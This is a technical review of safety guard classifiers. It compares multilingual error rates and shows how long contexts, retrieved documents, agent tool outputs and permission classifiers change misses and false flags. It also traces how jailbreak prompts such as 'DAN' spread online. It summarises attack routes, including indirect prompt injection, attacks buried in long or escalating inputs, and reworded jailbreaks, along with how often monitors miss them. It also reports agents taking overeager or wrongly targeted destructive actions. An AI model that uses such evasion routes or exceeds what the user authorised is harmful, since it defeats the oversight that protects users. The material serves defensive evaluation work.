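*OpenGuardrails* (2025) compared several open guard classifiers on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts for testing toxicity detection. The table gives each model's F1 score, on a scale of 0 to 100, and its size in billions of parameters.

| Guard classifier | English | Chinese | Spanish | Arabic | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7B | 93.9 | 80.6 | 80.3 | 17.3 | 41.5 |
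| ShieldGemma, 9B | 75.8 | 72.9 | 70.6 | 50.9 | 61.8 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0 | 47.4 | 48.3 | 46.6 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 90.2 | 85.2 | 85.3 | 75.7 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3Guard, 4B | 92.1 | 90.6 | 88.9 | 88.4 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 91.5 | 90.5 | 88.7 | 88.2 | 75.2 |

WildGuard had the best English score and by far the worst Arabic score, so an operator who tested it only in English would have missed the problem. Llama Guard 3 was almost equally accurate in every language, but only because its English score was also poor.

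The Qwen3Guard rows use its strict mode, which counts controversial items as unsafe. Its loose mode counts them as safe. The average English scores in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) use whichever mode did better on each test. An operator has to choose a mode before knowing the correct labels, and so should expect somewhat lower scores.

F1 does not show whether false positives or misses increased. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports them separately, and the guard's main weakness outside English was false positives. The 4-billion-parameter version wrongly flagged 60.7% of harmless items in Indic languages and 52.6% in Southeast Asian ones, while its miss rates stayed fairly low in every language group. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tested three guards on implicit hate speech and on harmless texts chosen for contrast. A small Qwen3Guard model flagged 40% to 50% of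 the harmless texts in ten languages, and about 65% of those that were replies opposing hate speech. PolyGuard, a guard built for 17 languages, scored between 0.54 and 0.87 depending on the language. It did best in English, where human annotators scored 0.99.

These rates presumably reflect difficult test items rather than live traffic, since no operator could run a service that blocked half of all harmless messages in Hindi. Still, they show that a classifier can perform poorly in a language by flagging too many harmless messages, a problem that operators may overlook if they worry only about missed attacks.

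Many people also write their language in Latin letters (romanisation) or mix two languages in one sentence (code-switching). The evidence on both is thin and mixed. *Going PLACES* (2026) collected code-switched prompts for image generators and ran them through two safety filters, both as written and with the non-English parts translated. One filter passed 2.13% of the prompts as written but flagged them in translation. But *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) found that language models' verdicts were more stable for romanised Urdu and mixed Urdu and English than for Urdu in its usual script, perhaps because romanised text shares more word fragments with English. That comparison used one dataset for each form of writing, one of them labelled for emotion instead of harm, and a model's verdicts can be stable but wrong.

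When the classifier misses a harmful request, the assistant may still refuse it. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that assistants' safeguards were only slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but that protection against jailbreaks was the weakest kind. The classifier and the assistant's own safeguards can therefore both be weaker in the same language.

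### Where the gap comes from

Developers have few harmful examples in most languages, and translation loses some of those they have. In HaloGuard's data, harmful items make up 45.4% of the English portion but only 28.7% of the Indic and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian portions, partly because the translating model refused more of the harmful records in those languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* links the thin data to the high false-positive rates. The link is plausible, but a shortage of harmful examples would more naturally make a classifier miss harmful content. A shortage of harmless examples that look dangerous could explain the false positives better.

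Translated test sets can hide a classifier's weaknesses in a new language. *PolyGuard* (2025) presents 1.91 million training interactions and a benchmark of 29,000 samples. *PL-Guard* (2025), which introduces a Polish benchmark, notes that PolyGuard relies heavily on machine translation. A translated prompt keeps the subject and idiom of the English original. It won't contain the slang a Polish teenager uses for a drug, so a classifier can do well on translated tests even if its training data never included that slang.

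Synthetic code-switched text has a similar flaw. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026), annotators judged many model-written sentences understandable but unnatural. One was an English question with only the words for "year" and "museum" changed to French. A classifier that handles such sentences correctly may still misclassify what bilingual people write.

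Recognizing some harms requires local knowledge. *AfriGuard* (2026), which covers ten African languages, includes a request for a speech making unfounded claims of a foreign-backed coup. An annotator needs to know what has happened in that country to label such a speech. Word lists do not supply that knowledge. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, a word-list filter caught implicit hate largely through words such as "gay" and "black", which also caused its false positives. An enlarged English list still missed 45.7% of the hate and wrongly flagged 70.2% of the harmless texts.

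A classifier that ranks messages well within each language can still produce many more false positives in some languages than in others if it uses one threshold for all of them. Suppose the scores of harmless English messages follow a bell curve, with the threshold 3.09 standard deviations above their average, so that 0.1% exceed it. If harmless messages in another language score about three-quarters of a standard deviation higher on average, 1% of them exceed the same threshold, which is ten times the English false-positive rate. Testing on a mixed collection such as WildChat may not reveal this, because the most common languages dominate the result. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also point out that WildChat's users chose an unusual interface and tend to be technical.

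### A tenth of the traffic and half of the false flags

The overall false-positive rate is an average of the rates for each group, weighted by the group's share of harmless traffic. If w is a group's share and f its false-positive rate, then

$$f_{\text{overall}} = \sum_g w_g f_g$$

Suppose a language grows from 2% to 10% of traffic, with a false-positive rate of 1% against 0.1% for everything else. For every million harmless requests, the counts are:

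| | At 2% of traffic | At 10% of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| False flags in the growing language | 200 | 1,000 |
| False flags in all other traffic | 980 | 900 |
| Overall false-positive rate | 0.118% | 0.19% |
| Growing language's share of false flags | 17% | 53% |

People who send a tenth of the traffic now receive more than half of the false flags, although the overall rate rises by only 0.072 percentage points, an increase that an operator might accept as a normal part of growth. Covariate shift alone produces this result, with no change in the classifier.

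An average miss rate can hide poor performance in a growing language. Suppose the classifier misses 30% of harmful requests in that language and 5% elsewhere, and harmful requests are equally common in both. If the language grows from 2% to 10% of traffic, the overall miss rate rises only from 5.5% to 7.5%. Operators therefore have to track error rates by group, starting with language and then script, since a classifier could do poorly on romanised Hindi even if its average for Hindi is good. They should measure the share of harmful items caught and the false-positive rate separately, as *BabelSafe* (2026) does when it compares multilingual guards.

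### Native data, translation and larger models

Native data is the most direct remedy for missing idiom and local knowledge. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes guards trained on several combinations of generic, culturally adapted and jailbreak examples in eleven languages. In one set of results, accuracy on user prompts was 84% to 86% in Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam and Marathi, and 87% in English. Accuracy for all languages combined was 82%, so it must have been lower in some of the others. These scores alone do not show how much the culturally adapted data contributed. *BanglaShield* (2026) applies the idea to different forms of writing by training one classifier on Bangla in its own script, romanised Bangla and code-switched text.

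Native data costs more than translation because speakers have to write or check it, and they may disagree about what counts as harmful. In French, all three guards in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* matched or exceeded the human annotators, which suggests that human labels are a less reliable standard in some languages than in others. *CREST* (2025) instead translates its training data into 13 widely used languages, chosen to represent clusters covering 100 languages in total. This gives an operator some coverage of languages without labelled data, but it cannot supply idioms that are missing from both the English originals and the translations.

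An operator can instead translate each message into English before classifying it. In *Going PLACES*, a filter flagged 2.13% of prompts only after translation, which is indirect evidence that this would catch some misses. But the prompts were for image generators, and some of the new flags may have been wrong. Translation also delays every answer and can make harmful slang look innocent. A translating model might refuse the most harmful messages, as happened when HaloGuard's developers built their data, so the operator would need a rule for untranslated messages.

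Larger base models help up to a point. Moving from the 0.6-billion to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard added 12.7 points in Arabic and 7.1 in Indonesian but only 1.9 in English, which is consistent with the small model mainly lacking knowledge of Arabic and Indonesian. Doubling the size again added nothing. Greater size helped HaloGuard less. Its larger version reduced false positives only a little in Indic languages and raised the miss rate in Southeast Asian languages from 8.7% to 12.0%.

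### Separate thresholds for each language

Setting a separate threshold for each language needs no retraining and would completely fix the problem in the example of the shifted bell curve. In the same example, raising the shared threshold until the overall false-flag rate returned to 0.118% would still leave the growing language with about 55% of the false flags, and the classifier would miss more attacks in every language.

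None of the guard evaluations described here reports a test of per-language thresholds, so the case for them rests on arithmetic. That arithmetic also suggests they won't work for every language. HaloGuard's larger version flagged 52.6% of harmless Southeast Asian items and missed 12.0% of harmful ones. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold high enough to cut the false-positive rate to 5% would raise the miss rate to about 70%. The scores of harmless and harmful items overlap too much for a new threshold to solve the problem, so the classifier needs better training. An operator can check whether a language needs a new threshold or better training by plotting the scores of labelled harmless and harmful items in that language.

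If one language has a lenient threshold, attackers might also write in that language to exploit it. An operator who raises a language's threshold should therefore test the new setting on attacks translated into that language, including attacks from people who do not normally use it.

### Languages too small to measure

An operator must identify a group before tracking it, and language detection works worst on some of the text that most needs checking. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a common detection tool known to mislabel romanised Hindi, romanised Urdu and code-switched text. They kept only a yes-or-no label, such as English or not English. If a production system labels romanised Hindi as English, the safety classifier's errors on that text are counted with those for the largest group, where they are hard to notice.

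Privacy rules hide other small groups. When Chatterji and colleagues linked usage to occupations, their data partner released figures only for groups of at least 100 users. In their example, 99 anaesthesiologists would be merged into a broader medical category. OpenAI's chart of fast-growing languages leaves out any language with fewer than a million active users. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* describes further safeguards, including delayed release and differential privacy, which typically adds random noise to hide any one person's contribution. The same amount of noise distorts a small count much more than a large one. A company's safety team may have access to more detailed data than the company publishes, but records that link people's language to their health or religion are sensitive inside a company too.

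Reviewers can measure the false-positive rate even in quite small groups, because they need to label only the flagged messages. Almost all traffic is harmless, so dividing the number of wrongly flagged messages by the group's total messages gives a close estimate of the rate. In a language with 500 messages a day, the classifier would wrongly flag three or four messages a week at a rate of 0.1% and about 35 at 1%, so a tenfold difference would show within a week.

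Misses are far harder to measure. If one message in a thousand is harmful, the same language produces about 15 harmful messages a month. With a miss rate of 5%, the classifier would let through fewer than one of them on average, and with a rate of 20% it would let through three. Even a reviewer who read all of the month's 15,000 messages could not reliably tell those two rates apart. Stratified sampling, which takes more items from small groups, does not solve this because there are too few harmful messages to sample. For such a language, the operator has to pool data from several months or several related languages, or ask native speakers to write test attacks.

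## New products, longer contexts and agents' tool outputs

When a company adds file uploads, document search or an agent to its assistant, the same users start sending its guard classifier longer texts, many of them written by strangers or other programs. A product launch can change the traffic this way in a day, whereas traffic in a new language may take months to grow.

### From Reddit posts to an assistant's logs

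Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, describe a self-harm detector developed at IBM. They built it from 40,000 Reddit posts, labelling posts from a forum about suicidal thoughts as self-harm and posts from a forum for teenagers as harmless. They then ran it on 20,000 prompts and responses from an internal assistant's logs. Five people had labelled these, and the researchers kept only those on which all five agreed.

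The table compares the original detector with two retrained versions.

| | Original, Reddit test posts | Original, assistant logs | Three-class version, logs | Two-class version, logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.1% | 30.2% | 82.2% | 75.2% |
| False-positive rate | 1.77% | 0.37% | 0.09% | 0.14% |
| Miss rate | 4.0% | 64.0% | 6.7% | 4.5% |

Zhang and Ren's own figures suggest that misses were a bigger problem than false refusals, although they say false refusals made detectors of this kind almost unusable in deployment. The published rates imply that only 89 of the 20,000 log items concerned self-harm, and that the detector found 32 of them and missed 57. It also flagged 74 harmless items, so seven in ten of its flags were wrong. That is still only about one harmless item in 270, a lower rate than on Reddit.

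Precision fell because self-harm made up about half of the Reddit test posts but less than 0.5% of the logs. If both error rates had stayed at their Reddit values, precision on the logs would have been about 20%, lower than the researchers measured. This mismatch in prevalence existed before launch, and anyone could have calculated its effect on precision then. The rise in the miss rate from 4% to 64%, by contrast, is a real loss of accuracy.

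The researchers had two hypotheses about the cause: that text written by language models differs from text written by people, and that an assistant covers far more subjects than two Reddit forums do. They report five experiments on the causes and possible remedies.

Running the Reddit test posts through a paraphrasing model, to test the effect of machine-written text, raised the miss rate from 4% to 30% but barely changed the false-positive rate. An automatic similarity measure rated more than 98% of the paraphrases as close in meaning to their originals. But one of the published examples scored 0.91 out of 1 even though it cuts the post to less than half its length and drops the sentence in which the writer mentions feeling alone. Some of the new misses may therefore come from lost content rather than from a machine's style.

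To widen the range of subjects, the researchers ran the detector over the assistant's logs, had people check the flagged items, and used the false positives as training data. The three-class version puts these false positives in a separate "neutral" class, while the two-class version uses them in place of the teenagers' posts. Both versions worked far better on the logs than the original, but the differences between them (18 false flags against 28, six misses against four) are too small to show which is better.

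The large drop in misses is odd, since the researchers had added only harmless examples. The original detector may have learned to tell one forum from the other, and the new examples may have forced it to rely on words that do indicate self-harm. Zhang and Ren don't say whether they kept the mined items out of the 20,000 used for testing. An overlap would make the measured false-positive rates too low, but it would not explain the drop in misses.

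### Long prompts

A product that accepts whole documents or code repositories gives the classifier longer inputs, even if users ask for the same things. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied this at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, using probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Each probe reads Gemini 2.5 Flash's internal activations, as the probes in Anthropic's system read Claude's.

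The researchers made long prompts by adding code from public repositories to a request. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the harmful prompts, the request came at the beginning, at the end or just before the last repository. The researchers had trained most of the probes only on shorter inputs and had set every probe's threshold using only short prompts.

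| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
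| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| Probe selected by the researchers | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted to classify | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 0.2% | 14.8% |

The simplest probe computes a score for each token and averages the scores. If a prompt has n tokens, of which k belong to the harmful request, then

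$$\text{score} = \frac{k}{n}\,s_{\text{harmful}} + \left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)s_{\text{harmless}}$$

where the two values of s are the average scores of the harmful and the harmless tokens. In a 200-token prompt with 100 harmful tokens, the harmful part supplies half of the score. In a 900,000-token prompt it supplies about one nine-thousandth, so the probe missed nearly every attack. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens still outweighed the request.

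Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt avoids this dilution but produces false positives. Suppose any one passage of harmless text has a probability p of scoring above the threshold by chance. The probability that at least one of n passages does so is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If p, the chance of wrongly flagging a harmless passage, is one in a million and passages are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 0.1% for 1,000 passages and 59% for 900,000. Real passages in one document resemble each other, so the rate should grow more slowly, but the table also shows more false flags on longer prompts. The linear probe that used its highest running average flagged 1.0% of short harmless prompts and 13.6% of long ones.

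The probe the researchers selected combines the two approaches by computing a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and taking the highest result. A single odd token therefore has less influence, but a short request still stands out. The probe missed 3.0% of long attacks without training on any long prompts. Adding long prompts to an attention probe's training data worked about as well but required 22 times the computing resources for training, because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory.

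An operator can infer very little about a classifier's error rate at one length from its error rate at another. Flash Lite missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones, even though it is a general-purpose language model.

### Conversations that turn harmful

Probes can also miss attacks that develop over a longer conversation. Kramár and colleagues generated conversations that begin with harmless or ambiguous security questions and become malicious over several turns. The selected probe missed 26% of these, about three times its miss rate on short attacks, although its training data included synthetic conversations of this kind. The running-average probe missed only 5% but flagged three-quarters of the harmless security conversations.

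Those harmless conversations were hard cases that imitated the opening of an attack, so the rates do not predict how often users would see a wrong flag. The rates are also imprecise. Every published rate for this set is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests that the set contained only 61 conversations.

A better way of combining token scores solved most of the length problem but did not solve the problem of escalating conversations. A long prompt still contains the harmful request in one piece, so the classifier only has to find it. In an escalating conversation, the evidence may lie in how later questions relate to earlier ones, which no ten-token stretch can show. A company that adds memory or longer chat histories to its product may therefore need new training data even if its classifier already handles long documents.

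Kramár and colleagues also tried sending only the prompts with uncertain probe scores, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gave a lower overall error than the probe or Flash alone, though with wide margins of uncertainty. It does not help with attacks that the probe scores as clearly harmless, and averaging tends to produce such scores when a harmful request is buried in a long document.

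### Retrieved documents

Many company assistants search a collection of documents and add the best matches to the user's question before the model answers. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), can change a classifier's verdict even if the documents are harmless. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five classifiers: three versions of Llama Guard, and two sizes of OpenAI's open model GPT-oss prompted to classify. Each classifier received 6,795 harmful queries, once alone and once with five Wikipedia passages. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that changed.

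As input classifiers, the guards changed 10.9% of their verdicts on average, and 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 did worst, changing its verdict on 24% of the queries. Of those changes, 90% were from right to wrong, so its miss rate rose by about 19 percentage points.

For output classifiers, the researchers kept each response the same and changed only whether the query beside it included the passages. On average, 8.4% of verdicts flipped. The responses had no labels, so the researchers checked 150 of the flips by hand and judged that 64% went from right to wrong. A guard's results as an input classifier did not predict its results as an output classifier. For example, the smaller GPT-oss model was the second most stable guard on inputs but the least stable on outputs.

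A single passage caused most of the effect, and increasing the number to ten added little. Random passages also caused flips, though fewer than relevant ones for most of the output classifiers. A different search method lowered the flip rates but did not eliminate flips. These results suggest that length is not the main cause, unlike in the Gemini results. She et al. suggest that the guards associate encyclopedic prose with safe content, or that extra material makes them uncertain and they default to "safe".

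Their test on 1,569 harmless queries that sound dangerous fits that explanation. About 14% of the input verdicts flipped, but here two-thirds of the flips corrected a false positive. So adding documents acts somewhat like raising the threshold, reducing false flags but increasing misses.

Two general remedies helped only a little. Having the larger GPT-oss model reason for longer lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 points on inputs and 1.5 on outputs. Telling the guards to ignore the retrieved text reduced flips in most cases, but for four of the five input classifiers, a larger share of the remaining flips changed a correct verdict to a wrong one.

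It may be simpler to classify the user's question before the system adds any documents, and to classify the response afterwards alongside the original question. The classifier then receives the kind of text it was built for. But a harmful document in the collection would go unchecked unless something else scans it, and a response that summarises a document can be hard to judge without that document. Combined text, however, can be hard to label. One record in Zhang and Ren's data contains a suicidal post as context, a request to learn Python and an ordinary answer about installing Python, so any single label for the whole record would be wrong about part of it.

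### Text that neither the user nor the assistant wrote

An agent's tool outputs include source code, error logs, web pages and emails. Some of this text may contain an indirect prompt injection, an instruction that someone has planted for the agent to follow.

An instruction planted in a tool output doesn't have to look harmful. "Send the report to this address" is an ordinary request when it comes from a user but an attack when it comes from a web page. If the classifier receives only the words, the correct label for the same input differs between the chat product and the agent product, which is concept shift. More training data won't fix that unless the input also marks where each piece of text came from.

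Planted instructions often contain typical phrases, such as an order to disregard earlier instructions, and a detector can learn to rely on these phrases. It would then wrongly flag a security team's training material, a bug report that quotes an attack, or the test files of another detector. Coding agents read such files more often than chat users paste them. In a related task, resemblance to an attack also raised false positives. The selected Gemini probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts but 6.7% of harmless security questions that looked like attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% and 14.1%. Cybersecurity classifiers have the same problem with legitimate coding traffic.

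The harm from such a false positive depends on the product. In Claude Code, the probe that scans tool outputs only adds a warning for the agent. If a product deleted the suspicious text instead, the agent could fail at an ordinary task, such as summarising a report on prompt injection.

### Judging a message, a tool call or a session

An agent may make hundreds of tool calls for one request, so its developer also has to decide what a single item is.

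Existing chat classifiers are suited to judging individual messages, but many of an agent's worst errors involve no harmful message. Anthropic describes a case from its incident log in which a user made a harmless request to cancel a job, and Claude searched the cluster and wrongly tried to delete the job with the most similar name.

Judging each tool call would catch that deletion before it happened. It works less well if the harm comes from a combination of calls, such as copying a confidential file into a folder and later publishing the folder. The classifier also needs information about what the user authorised, because the same deletion can be right in one session and wrong in another.

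A whole session contains all the evidence, but most of that evidence arrives after the damage. Sessions are also long, so a session classifier is exposed to the dilution and false positives seen in long prompts. Reviewing sessions afterwards is still useful for measurement. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it reported results from a model that had graded sessions flagged by the company's safety systems in May and June 2026. Among these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users had chosen their own mode, and their choice may have depended partly on how risky their work was.

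Error rates also depend on whether the unit is a call or a session. If the classifier wrongly blocks a share f of harmless calls, and errors are independent, the share of harmless n-call sessions with at least one wrong block is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| False-positive rate per call | Sessions of 25 calls | Sessions of 200 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 10% | 55% |
| 8.5% | 89% | almost all |

The two rates in the table are for auto mode's full classifier and for its fast first stage alone. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false positives because, without the second stage, nearly every session would include a wrong block. The rates are also the reason a block in Claude Code leads to a retry instead of ending the session. As agents work for longer, the share of users who encounter a false positive rises even if the rate per call stays the same.

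### What auto mode's classifier judges

Anthropic tested other inputs before it settled on tool calls and the user's messages. Adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, those that go beyond what the user authorised. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

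Withholding tool outputs from the classifier protects it from instructions planted in them, but also hides where the details of an agent's action came from. If the agent deletes a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot distinguish a job number the agent found in a search from one it made up.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier instead identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a request to tidy up a pull request does not authorise overwriting the branch's history. Anthropic found no change to the classifier's instructions that fixed this without doing more harm than good. Because these misses share a cause, the classifier doesn't get an independent chance to stop the agent at each dangerous call in a session.

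The miss rate varied widely with the test data. The full system missed 17% of the 52 real overeager actions but only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The two sets contain different harms, so the figures don't conflict, but a team with only the synthetic set would have expected a miss rate about a third as high.

The classifier also depends on the product to identify who is speaking. To measure auto mode's verdicts, *Ajar* (2026) first put the instruction for each test call in the user's message, and auto mode allowed every call. The verdicts became useful only after the researchers moved the instruction to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model. Allowing the calls is reasonable for a classifier that checks whether the user authorised an action. It becomes dangerous in a product that puts support tickets or incoming emails in the user's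 message, because a stranger's text then counts as permission.

A version of this problem arises in Claude Code when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives its instructions as a user message, so everything it does looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier on the delegation and again, when the second agent returns its results, on that agent's actions. A flag from the second check only adds a warning.

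Some actions never reach the classifier. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of Claude Code's auto mode, used 128 infrastructure tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or risk was not. It reports a miss rate of 81% over 253 actions that changed something. According to BestHub's summary of the test, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 93 of those actions were file edits that auto mode allows without classification, and every unsafe edit among them counted as a miss.

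The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so the 81% figure does not estimate performance on ordinary work. A better classifier could not have caught the file edits, because Anthropic exempts edits inside the project folder on the grounds that users can review and reverse them with version control. That reasoning is sound for source code but weaker for a configuration file that another system loads automatically. The version tested in *Shall We Approve?* (October 2026) still had this exemption. That comparison ran auto mode with a GPT-5.6 model as the classifier, so its results would not carry over directly to the classifier that Anthropic's customers use.

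### Newer tests and new products

In August 2026, Anthropic announced results from several more tests that it had run or commissioned. In one, a research vendor showed each of 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command during a coding session. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. The comparison supports replacing users' habitual approvals with a classifier, but it is weaker evidence about unclear cases, where the earlier test had found the misses.

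Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Flag rates from before and after the change are not directly comparable because the classifier's input changed.

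Trajectory Labs tested indirect prompt injection on three Claude models in auto mode, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of them. This is weaker evidence about the classifier than it seems, because the models left it almost nothing to stop. Without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about two in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger later claimed an 80% success rate for an attack that hid harmful code in a downloaded archive.

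Anthropic measured its 0.4% false-positive rate on its own employees' tool calls, and the August announcement gives no newer rate for customers. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let certain shell commands run without approval. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, so commands that used to run unchecked now go to the classifier. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a third-party guide, reports that by November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode.

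In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on three subscription plans. It said it had used its findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but the published data covers only Claude Code. There, the classifier by default trusts only the code repository in which the user is working. Someone who asks an agent to arrange meetings or edit a spreadsheet has no repository, so the classifier must define what it trusts in some other way, and the earlier error rates may not apply.

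### Checks before attaching a classifier to a new product

An operator can find many of these problems before launch, mostly with small tests.

- Print the exact text that the classifier will receive for a few dozen real tasks. Mark who wrote each part, and find out what happens to text that exceeds the classifier's limit. She and colleagues had to leave Llama Guard 2 out of their tests with eight or more passages because most of the queries no longer fitted.

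- Have two people label those items under the existing policy. If they disagree about whose words count as a request, or about a harmless question next to a harmful document, the policy needs a new rule before anyone measures accuracy.

- List every action the product can take and compare it with the actions that reach the classifier. Any action that skips it needs another safeguard or a stated reason.

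- Run the classifier on harmless traffic from a pilot, in a shadow deployment if possible, and count false flags by length, source and type of action. If it flags none of 3,000 harmless items, the false-positive rate is probably below 0.1%. Then convert the rate into wrong flags per session, using the session lengths expected after launch.

- Put known harmful requests into the new format at the beginning, middle and end of long inputs, and spread others over several turns. With 400 examples of one kind, a measured miss rate of 10% has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

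- Classify the same items with and without the new material, such as retrieved documents, and calculate the flip rate. This needs no labels, so it can cover thousands of real items. Reviewers can then label a sample of the flips to see which way the errors go.

- In a chained system, record how many of the planted attacks reach the stronger classifier. The low-compute classifiers that Majhi and colleagues tested would have kept most unfamiliar attacks from getting that far.

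- Plot the scores of the labelled items, as for a new language, to see whether the product needs a new threshold or a retrained classifier. For retraining, use the false positives from the pilot, as Zhang and Ren did with those from their logs, but keep a separate set of pilot items for the final test.

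## Jailbreak communities and keeping red-team data current

People who write jailbreaks change their prompts in response to safeguards, just as users respelled words to get past earlier filters. To keep up, the classifier's developer needs a steady supply of red-team data, the attack examples that testers write or generate for training and testing.

### How jailbreaks spread in 2023

The most detailed count of shared jailbreaks, *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), covers ChatGPT's first year. It draws on 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord servers, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets, of which 1,405 were jailbreaks. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 632 of which shared only one. Another 28 accounts kept producing them for more than 100 days. The busiest of these posted 36 in 250 days, first targeting GPT-3.5, then GPT-4 and Google's Bard as those models appeared.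 About 13,500 accounts had joined the subreddit r/ChatGPTJailbreak but only 183 had posted prompts there, so most members presumably came to read and copy.

Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into 131 clusters of similarly worded prompts, which they call "communities". About nine in ten clusters held fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters came from two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the larger ones came from 24 accounts on seven sources and lasted 208 days. The researchers suggest that people copy and vary a prompt once it has proved effective. That is plausible, but a cluster with more posts will almost always span a longer period, so the two lifetimes are weak evidence of how long any one prompt kept working.

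The most widespread cluster of jailbreak prompts descends from "DAN" ("do anything now"), which tells the assistant to play a character without rules. It appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other subreddits and Discord about a month later. It stopped spreading after October, possibly because OpenAI kept patching its models.

Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62% of each month's jailbreaks until August 2023, but from September websites supplied more than 75%. Jailbreaks had typically reached the websites last, an average of 23 days after first appearing on Reddit or Discord. One cluster took 109 days to spread from Discord to a website and 142 days to reach Reddit, apparently because its creators had asked others to keep it off public sites to avoid detection. A developer who monitored only public pages would have learned of it more than three months late.

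The version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released on 6 November 2023 mostly blocked particular jailbreak texts, and the techniques behind them still worked. About 71% of the jailbreaks succeeded less than a tenth of the time on that version. But when Shen and colleagues changed 10% of the words in the most effective ones, their success rate rose from 48% to 86%.

### Communities in 2025 and 2026

By May 2025, r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 141,000 users, according to *Dark LLMs* (2025), roughly ten times as many as Shen and colleagues had counted. Reddit banned the subreddit that December, according to PiunikaWeb (2025), which also noted that X's terms of service would forbid "jailbreaking" from 15 January 2026. Any developer who had been collecting attacks mainly from the subreddit suddenly lost that source, though its members could move elsewhere.

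Newer studies are narrower than the 2023 count. For *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected 198 attacks from online communities between January and May 2025 and tested them on nine commercial models. They found that attacks transferred poorly from one model to another. In the 2023 study, the most effective prompts succeeded more than 90% of the time on four models besides ChatGPT and GPT-4, although people had mostly written them for ChatGPT. If transfer has declined, attacks collected against a competitor's model are now less useful. However, the two studies used different models and prompts, and 198 attacks is a small sample.

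Developers will also find different things on different forums. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of people who make sexual images of others without consent, found that 4chan users discussed jailbroken general-purpose models, while Reddit posts mostly promoted commercial tools. On cybercrime forums, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) found long threads about jailbroken models and many requests for free access, but very little discussion of whether the models had helped anyone commit a crime. The amount of discussion on a forum is therefore a weak measure of the threat.

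Some harmful use may move away from services with safety classifiers. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) examined 16,106 listings on three underground forums and confirmed 32 that involved uncensored models, which lack the usual safety training. Twenty advertised applications, and in the other 12 skilled users explained how to build one. If an operator's classifier flags fewer attacks, some attackers may have switched to such tools.

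People try to jailbreak new models as soon as they are released. On 10 June 2026, a day after Claude Fable 5's release, a Russian-speaking forum user claimed to have bypassed its restrictions on security topics. ZeroFox, a security company, reported the claim without confirming it. Willison (2026) noted that by 16 June the White House had its own report on a Fable 5 jailbreak.

### How blocking changes the traffic

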